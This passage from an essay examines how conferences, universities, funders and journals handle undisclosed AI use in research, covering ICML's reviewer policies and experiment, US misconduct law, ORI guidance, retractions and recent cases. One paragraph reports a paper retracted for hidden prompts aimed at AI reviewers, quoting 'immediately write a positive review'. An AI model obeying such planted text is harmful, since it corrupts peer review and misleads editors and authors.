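But co-authors had no good way to supervise their nominee afterwards. ICML showed each reviewer's assigned policy only to that reviewer and told reviewers not to discuss submissions with anyone without approval. A co-author who wanted to check the nominee's reviews would have been asking the nominee to break confidentiality. Joint liability is therefore harder to justify here than under arXiv's rule on false references, because any co-author can look up a reference. Some of Kim and colleagues' respondents suggested banning offenders from reviewing or submitting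 for several years, which would put more of the penalty on the person responsible.

Briefly's *Major conference catches illicit AI use*, a summary of a *Nature* article, quotes another critic, a researcher in Lausanne, who said that the rejections "will only demotivate all the reviewers" and push them towards policies that allow AI. Other researchers in the summary supported the rejections and wanted more conferences to do the same. The critic is right about the incentive, because in 2026 a reviewer who copied from a chatbot under Policy A could have a paper rejected, while one who did the same under Policy B faced no test that ICML acted on. If the conference keeps both policies, careless reviewers have good reason to choose B.

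### A randomised comparison of the policies

ICML also used the two policies to run an experiment. Kim and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors had allowed Policy B and randomly moved a tenth of them (1,686) to Policy A. Only Policy A reviewers could review those papers, while reviewers under either policy could review the other 15,191.

| | Moved to Policy A | Left open to Policy B |
|---|---|---|
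| Papers accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score (1 to 6) | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence (1 to 5) | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length | 3,383 characters | 3,633 characters |

The differences in acceptance and scores were small enough to be due to chance. Reviews were about 7 per cent longer where Policy B was allowed, and area chairs rated them 0.08 higher on a scale from −2.5 to 2.5. Adjusting for length removed about half of that advantage, so area chairs may partly have been rewarding longer reviews.

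In a second comparison, the researchers randomly assigned reviewers who had accepted either policy, 1,008 to A and 912 to B. On the 940 papers with reviews from both groups, Policy B reviewers again wrote slightly more, but on average the scores differed by only 0.002 points. Area chairs rated the two groups' reviews about equally.

These results show the effect of assigning a policy, not the effect of using an LLM, because many reviewers ignored the ban. In the second comparison, Pangram classed 48.2 per cent of reviews under Policy A as human-written, against 35.4 per cent under Policy B. If the ban changed only about 13 reviews in every 100, the difference in average scores between the groups would be about an eighth of the average effect of LLM use on those reviews. The data are compatible with a difference of up to about 0.07 points, so LLM use could have moved the affected scores by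 about half a point without the experiment detecting it.

The gap in LLM use may have been much larger than that, since 91.5 per cent of Policy B reviewers in the survey said they had used an LLM, compared with 22.5 per cent under Policy A. With a gap of 69 percentage points, the largest effect the study could have missed would be about a tenth of a point. Not all the survey respondents had been randomly assigned, so the truth may lie between the two estimates.

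The experiment provides little evidence that a ban changes decisions about papers, but changing decisions was not Policy A's only purpose. Nearly 30 per cent of papers had authors who did not want their work fed to an LLM, and a ban can satisfy that wish even if scores stay the same. The ban also influenced many reviewers, as 61.7 per cent of the 609 who explained why they had not used an LLM cited the policy.

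Several respondents suggested that conferences should supply an LLM that records how reviewers use it. NeurIPS is trying this in its 2026 *AI reviewing experiment*, with volunteer reviewers and papers whose authors agreed. One group of reviewers works without an LLM, one uses it with minimal guidance, and one gets more structured instructions. The system logs every prompt and answer, and area chairs assess the reviews without knowing which group wrote them. Because the organisers replace all names with random codes, nobody can use these logs to discipline reviewers. A conference that kept names could check whether a reviewer had asked the LLM to explain a paper or to judge it, which ICML could not do under Policy B. However, it could check this only for reviewers who used the tool it supplied.

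## From a broken rule to a penalty

ICML could reject 497 papers without asking why their nominated reviewers had used an LLM. A US university that accuses a scientist of research misconduct has to prove more than ICML did, including what the scientist knew when it happened. A journal can retract a paper without blaming anybody. As a result, one researcher may lose a paper over hidden AI use, another may lose a job, and a third may face no further action.

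### The four federal tests

The federal regulation on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research that the Public Health Service (PHS) supports. The PHS is the group of US health agencies that includes NIH. The regulation also covers grant applications that never won any money. Under the text in the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, a university or the health department can make a finding only if it establishes four things:

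- The researcher fabricated, falsified or plagiarised something.
- Doing so was a significant departure from the accepted practices of the relevant research community.
- The researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly.
- A preponderance of the evidence supports the allegation, which means it is more likely true than not.

The three offences have narrow definitions, which Fordham University's *Public Health Service Regulation* reproduces from the 2005 version of the rules. Fabrication is making up data or results and recording or reporting them. Falsification is manipulating materials or changing data so that the record misrepresents the research. Plagiarism is taking another person's ideas, results or words without credit. Spector-Bagdady writes in *The Need for Prospective Integrity Standards for the Use of Generative AI* that a 2024 revision left the standards for a finding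 unchanged. A scientist who has a chatbot write her discussion section and conceals this has broken many journals' rules but hasn't made up any data. A federal finding is unlikely unless the chatbot copied someone else's work.

The 2024 revision defined "accepted practices" as the "commonly accepted professional codes or norms" of the researchers and institutions that apply for and receive PHS awards. It also defined acting recklessly as proposing, performing, reviewing or reporting research with "indifference to a known risk of fabrication, falsification, or plagiarism" (reprinted in CustomsMobile's *42 CFR 93.231*).

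Recklessness will probably matter most in AI cases, because few researchers ask a chatbot to invent things but many know that it might. The closest precedent, a 2018 case that Spector-Bagdady describes, did not involve AI. A scientist named Kreipke joined a laboratory that he knew was disorganised and kept poor records. An administrative judge held that he was reckless to assume that the material he put into grants, articles and posters was reliable. A researcher who knows that chatbots make up results and pastes in their output unread is in much the same position. But the judge defined recklessness as acting "without proper caution", and a standard of "indifference" may be harder to prove. For example, someone who checked 20 of 500 AI summaries and missed the bad ones may have been careless without being indifferent.

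The university or the health department carries the burden of proof. A researcher who pleads honest error must prove it, also by a preponderance of the evidence, but the committee must consider any credible evidence of honest error when it decides whether the university has proved its case. If the evidence for recklessness and for honest error is evenly balanced, neither side has proved its point, so there should be no finding of misconduct.

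Missing records count against a researcher only if she knowingly destroyed them after learning of the allegation, or if she claims to have them and refuses to hand them over. A scientist who routinely deletes her chats, and did so a year before anyone complained, has done neither, but she has lost her best evidence of an honest mistake.

### What the integrity office says about AI

On 14 August 2026 the Office of Research Integrity (ORI) released guidance on generative AI for universities that investigate misconduct. The University of Arizona's *Generative AI in Research*, a guide for its researchers, explains that ORI's guidance creates no new rules and applies existing definitions to AI.

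Universities can't rely on detectors alone. The Office of Research Integrity (ORI) describes the task as deciding whether the evidence proves misconduct "beyond the use of AI detectors alone". In Ankura's reading, the committee must corroborate a flag with research records, witnesses or forensic analysis. ORI set no minimum accuracy for detectors. The standard of proof is only just over 50 per cent, so a flag from a good detector can easily be enough to establish that AI wrote a passage. The main problem is that this wouldn't show that anything in the passage was false or stolen. ORI also warns that plagiarism checkers may miss copied material inside AI-written text, so people may need to do more of the reading in these cases.

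Disclosing AI use can help researchers answer an allegation, but it does not excuse everything. ORI recommends that researchers name any generative AI tool they used and explain how they used it. If a team writes in its Methods section that a chatbot filled in missing blood-pressure readings with plausible values, a committee could still find that no one in the field accepts the practice. Leaving the chatbot out of the paper or describing its role inaccurately may be evidence of fabrication or falsification.

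According to the University of Arizona, ORI also warns about tools that alter data without the user noticing, such as a smartphone camera that automatically changes the images it takes. The researcher then has to prove honest error. This is hard for someone who photographed a gel with her phone, and the original image files may be her only evidence.

University and funder AI policies can help a committee decide what "accepted practice" is. If a university bans AI-made images in research papers, a departure from accepted practice is easier to prove than if it has no rule about them. Ankura cautions that a breach of a university's AI policy should not automatically count as research misconduct, and that an act that falls short of misconduct may still break a funder's or journal's rules.

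Local policies can also make it unclear whether a researcher departed from accepted practice. Arizona's guide borrows a scheme in which researchers may choose whether to disclose using AI to brainstorm or find references. The guide also notes that ORI's recommendation for PHS-funded work is broader, and it tells researchers to disclose when in doubt. If a scientist there relied on the scheme and did not disclose, a committee would have to decide whether she had departed from accepted practice. It should probably find that she had not, since her own university had told her that disclosure was optional.

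### When a false reference is fabrication

In May 2026, NIH and ORI staff published a joint reminder about AI that listed situations they may treat as misconduct. One was presenting AI-generated, non-existent references "overtly as real", which NIH said "could constitute data fabrication". Under ORI's narrower August guidance, a hallucinated reference may fall outside the definition of fabrication, which concerns data or results. It can still count as fabrication when the references are themselves data, as in a literature review.

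The two texts don't strictly contradict each other, since both use "could" and "may" throughout. But someone who read only the May reminder would think any invented reference might lead to a federal case.

A paper on a new blood-pressure drug might cite a non-existent article in its introduction for the claim that high blood pressure is common. The reference is false, but the trial's results would be the same without it. In a meta-analysis, which pools the results of earlier trials, an invented source can change the result. If four real trials of equal size each found a reduction of 2 points, and a chatbot supplied a non-existent fifth of the same size with a reduction of 7, the average rises from 2 to 3. The authors have then used an invented trial as data and reported a result that the real trials didn't find.

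Some cases lie between these. A modeller might use an infection rate from a non-existent paper in her simulation, which makes the reference a source of data even though the study isn't a review. "Literature review" is also ambiguous, because it can mean a systematic review or the background chapter of a thesis. Asking whether the results would change without the reference would sort most cases, though ORI hasn't proposed that test.

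Even when a hallucinated reference counts as data, the university has to prove the researcher's state of mind. NIH has now warned applicants about hallucinated references, so it is becoming harder for researchers to claim they didn't know the risk. arXiv's moderators can ban an author over such a reference without deciding whether it was data.

The National Science Foundation (NSF), a federal agency that funds research in most fields of science outside medicine, addresses AI in its definition of misconduct. The passage that NIH quotes covers fabrication, falsification and plagiarism that a person commits directly or through "other persons, entities, or tools, including [AI]-based tools". An NSF-funded scientist therefore can't argue that the chatbot did the fabricating, though intent still has to be considered. Arizona's guide adds that applicants should explain their AI use in the project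 description, or NSF may flag the project for misconduct. That goes further than the quoted definition, because failing to explain a tool isn't in itself fabrication, falsification or plagiarism.

### What journals can do

Before publication, an editor can settle most problems by writing to the authors. If a manuscript's AI field is empty, an editorial assistant can return it without any inquiry. When an editor suspects undisclosed use, a COPE forum advises asking about it without making an accusation, according to The Scholarly Kitchen's *From Detection to Disclosure* (2025). The editor writes neutrally that features of the manuscript are consistent with AI assistance, then asks the authors to clarify and update the disclosure statement. Editors should avoid rejecting a paper on suspicion alone, but may reject it if the authors can't satisfy their concerns. If evidence of misconduct emerges,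 the journal can take it to the authors' institution.

After publication there are three main remedies. This table follows the criteria that Science Editor's *Committee on Publication Ethics Updates Retraction Guidelines* draws from COPE's 2025 guidance, with invented AI examples:

| Remedy | When it applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Correction | A small error that doesn't affect the conclusions and has no link to misconduct | The authors forgot to say that a chatbot had tidied their English |
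| Expression of concern | Credible and significant concerns, but inconclusive evidence or an unfinished investigation | Readers doubt a dataset, and the authors can't yet produce the records |
| Retraction | Clear evidence of unreliable or misrepresented findings, or of misconduct | The authors reported AI-generated survey answers as coming from people |

COPE's wording doesn't separate these cases as clearly. Retraction Watch's *New COPE retraction guidelines address paper mills, third parties, and more* quotes COPE as saying that journals should consider retracting papers with "any form of misrepresentation". The examples are deception, fraud, identity theft or fictitious authorship, and "undisclosed involvement of artificial intelligence (AI)". The last phrase sets no minimum amount of AI use, so read literally, it puts the authors who forgot to mention that a chatbot tidied their text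 in the same category as a paper mill. A sensible editor would ask whether the omission misled readers about the findings and would correct the paper if it hadn't, but another editor could cite the same phrase and retract.

Editors have mostly been too lenient. Glynn (2024, updated November 2025) analysed 768 examples of suspected undeclared AI text in the academic literature. Journals had corrected very few of them after publication, often inadequately. Glynn concludes that publishers must enforce their policies at least where they can detect a breach.

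COPE also says that editors should retract as soon as possible once they are convinced that a paper is seriously flawed, without waiting for an uncooperative author or the outcome of a university's investigation. Andrew Grey of the University of Auckland, who has exposed many unreliable papers, welcomed this but told Retraction Watch that the timing was still too vague and that a notice should follow a decision within weeks. If the inquiry will take several months, the editor should publish an expression of concern in the meantime. ICMJE's *Scientific Misconduct* requires the retraction notice to give the reason and lets editors ask an institution to vouch for a fraudulent author's earlier papers.

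Journals can move faster than universities because they don't have to prove intent. Spector-Bagdady recounts the long dispute over a 1986 paper in *Cell* by the biologists Thereza Imanishi-Kari and David Baltimore. The paper was retracted in 1991 because poor record-keeping had led to errors, but investigators eventually cleared both biologists of misconduct. Both outcomes were reasonable, because readers needed to know that the data were unreliable whatever the researchers had intended.

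### What decided recent cases

Times Higher Education's *AI prompt paper retracted by publisher after investigation* (2026) reports that in November 2026 Taylor & Francis retracted a paper containing hidden prompts to AI reviewers, such as "immediately write a positive review". The publisher said these phrases breached its editorial policies. The evidence was in the paper itself, and it is hard to see how such a phrase could get there by accident.

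In August, Denmark's national misconduct board found that Hans Bonde, a sports historian at the University of Copenhagen, had used AI to fabricate passages of text and sources in a research article, according to B.T.'s *Professor brugte fiktive kilder lavet af kunstig intelligens* (2026). Bonde admits that he made mistakes. Anyone can check whether a cited source exists, and his admission left less to dispute.

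A month later, Sweden's national committee dismissed a similar case against Virginia Dignum, a professor of responsible AI at Umeå University, according to Retraction Watch's *Misconduct case dropped against AI expert after claims of AI use* (2026). Critics had alleged that her book *The AI Paradox* contained hallucinated references and other signs of AI use. Unlike Bonde, Dignum disputed the charge about her references.

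The most prominent case of the year was a review, not a misconduct proceeding. After an AI detector flagged writing by Dartmouth College's provost, Santiago Schnell (Williams, 2026, *Dartmouth provost resigns after AI detector flags his writing*), the college's president asked five people to review it. The reviewers deliberately used neither Pangram nor any other AI tool, and compared his conduct with the AI rules of the publications that had printed his work. Dartmouth College's *Review of Concerns Regarding AI Use by Provost Santiago Schnell* (2026) found that he had used AI to "meaningfully alter" his writing in breach of at least one publication's requirements, had clearly violated a national newspaper's stated policy by not disclosing his AI use, and had not been forthcoming.

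Schnell had published at least 30 pieces since July 2025. ABC News' *Dartmouth provost resigns following accusations he used artificial intelligence for writing* (2026) notes that one was a *Washington Post* column about cheating with AI. The reviewers acknowledged limits in the evidence, and their firmest finding on disclosure concerned an outlet with a stated rule. They also wrote that he had fallen short of three Dartmouth codes, but they did not apply the complaint procedures for those codes or recommend discipline. He resigned within days of the report. No one had to show fabrication or plagiarism, because a provost who had misled his colleagues about AI could hardly go on leading them.

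A Zurich case about faulty images in papers, not the use of AI to write them, shows how much intent can matter. 李 and 李 (2026), in *调查坐实教授19篇论文有问题，校方：不构成科研不端*, report that the University of Zurich examined 36 papers by the neuropathologist Adriano Aguzzi and found serious scientific errors in seven on which he was both last and corresponding author. But it found no misconduct, because the evidence did not prove that he had knowingly published false results or had been negligent in his supervision. This was so even though Zurich's rules cover negligence, which is easier to prove than the recklessness that US rules require.

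The investigators had found most of the image problems with AI checking software, and they refused to hold Aguzzi to a standard of checking that didn't exist when he published. The same reasoning could protect researchers who trusted AI output in early 2023, but it will be less help to those who do so now.

### Sixty people who never existed

Suppose a psychologist with an NIH grant plans to survey 240 shift workers about sleep but recruits only 180. She has a language model generate the other 60 sets of answers and writes in her paper that "240 shift workers completed the survey". A colleague reports her to the university.

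**Fabrication.** She made up data and reported them as the answers of real people. Generating artificial answers is not fabrication in itself, since researchers openly use synthetic data to test software. If the paper had said that a model produced 60 of the 240 responses, there would be no false report. The study might still be bad, and a journal might reject it, but the fabrication charge would be much weaker.

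The committee doesn't need an AI policy to decide whether there was a departure from accepted practice, because no field accepts invented participants. NIH's May reminder still helps, since it lists generating data with AI and claiming to have obtained them another way as possible fabrication or falsification.

**State of mind.** The psychologist says she made the 60 rows to test her analysis script and merged the files by mistake. That would be an honest error, but she has to prove it. A saved prompt in which she asked for "dummy rows to test the script" would support her, and so would a file with "test" in its name. A prompt in which she asked for answers that matched the other 180 and strengthened the main result would be very strong evidence that she intended to fabricate data. If she has kept no chats, the committee will have to rely on what she did next, such as whether she told her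 co-authors that recruitment had stopped at 180.

**Preponderance of the evidence.** The university compares the paper with records that the psychologist doesn't control. The finance office paid 180 participants, the survey company's server logged 180 sessions, and there are 180 consent forms. These records make it far more likely than not that 60 participants didn't exist. ORI's guidance points to similar evidence, including purchasing records and facility access logs.

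The data alone might not have exposed her. Spector-Bagdady describes a study in *JAMA Ophthalmology* that used GPT-4 to invent a dataset favouring one kind of eye surgery over another. Expert analysts found the data "seemingly authentic".

The result could be different if the psychologist had interviewed 180 real people and her transcription software had inserted sentences that nobody said, as Spector-Bagdady reports of OpenAI's Whisper. The paper would still contain false data, but she would have been reckless only if she knew of the risk and was indifferent to it. An email from her university warning about the software would show that she could have known. Her notes from checking ten transcripts against the recordings would suggest that she wasn't indifferent.

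### How much should count as misconduct

The publisher Frontiers argued in *AI in research* (2026) that the research community should stop treating every AI-related issue as misconduct when AI use is normal and its limits are unclear. Times Higher Education's *Authors, reviewers and editors should not be left to endure AI anxiety* similarly argues that editors should step in when the process authors declare doesn't match the article's substance, instead of asking only whether they used AI. Ohio State University already separates some of these cases by sending credible allegations of plagiarism, or of data fabricated or falsified with generative AI, to its misconduct process.

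A finding of misconduct can end a career, so it would be absurd to make one over an undeclared grammar check. But if only fabrication, falsification and plagiarism lead to penalties, a researcher who hides heavy AI use risks very little, because investigators may never be able to prove that it led to any of the three.

Spector-Bagdady proposes that the government and universities set accepted practices for AI as requirements in advance. If an accepted practice is to disclose that AI generated a figure, a researcher who doesn't disclose it should face a response for that alone. US research on human subjects already works this way, and a scientist who skips a required step has broken the rules even if no participant comes to harm. Misconduct rules instead require proof of wrongdoing afterwards. She expects this to stop working because AI tools will make unintentional errors more common and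 help people who want to cheat invent convincing data, so intent will be harder to establish.

The older argument against checking scientists in advance is that it damages trust. Spector-Bagdady quotes Arnold Relman, who edited the *New England Journal of Medicine* when a fraud came to light in the 1980s and thought that asking authors for their raw data would "probably poison the air" between authors and editors. That worry is less convincing now that many journals routinely ask for data.

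A better objection is that researchers get less guidance on AI disclosure than on research with human subjects. An ethics committee tells a scientist what she must do before she starts, so she can't easily break a condition by misunderstanding it. Most researchers have no such advice about AI disclosure, and Oxford University Press's survey found that many don't know what to report. Penalising any failure to disclose would punish many people who meant to comply. Spector-Bagdady's proposal is fair only for requirements as specific as an ethics committee's conditions, and the response to a first breach should be small, such as a correction and a warning.

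Federal misconduct findings are too rare to give researchers much reason to fear one, even at ORI's usual rate of about ten a year. In 2025 ORI released two, the fewest since at least 2006, and that count includes every kind of misconduct. It released three in 2021, which a spokesperson blamed on closures and staffing during the pandemic. In 2025 the health department cut thousands of jobs, and ORI's staff page, which had listed about two dozen people in March, disappeared from its website. Published findings don't reflect all of the office's work, a former director told Retraction Watch in 2016, because some cases end without a finding.

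A university that adopts specific rules would not need ORI for most AI cases. If it requires researchers to save the prompts and outputs behind any AI-generated data, an integrity officer can ask the psychologist for them. If she has none, she has broken the rule, whatever she intended, and the university can make her correct the paper while it investigates the 60 missing people.
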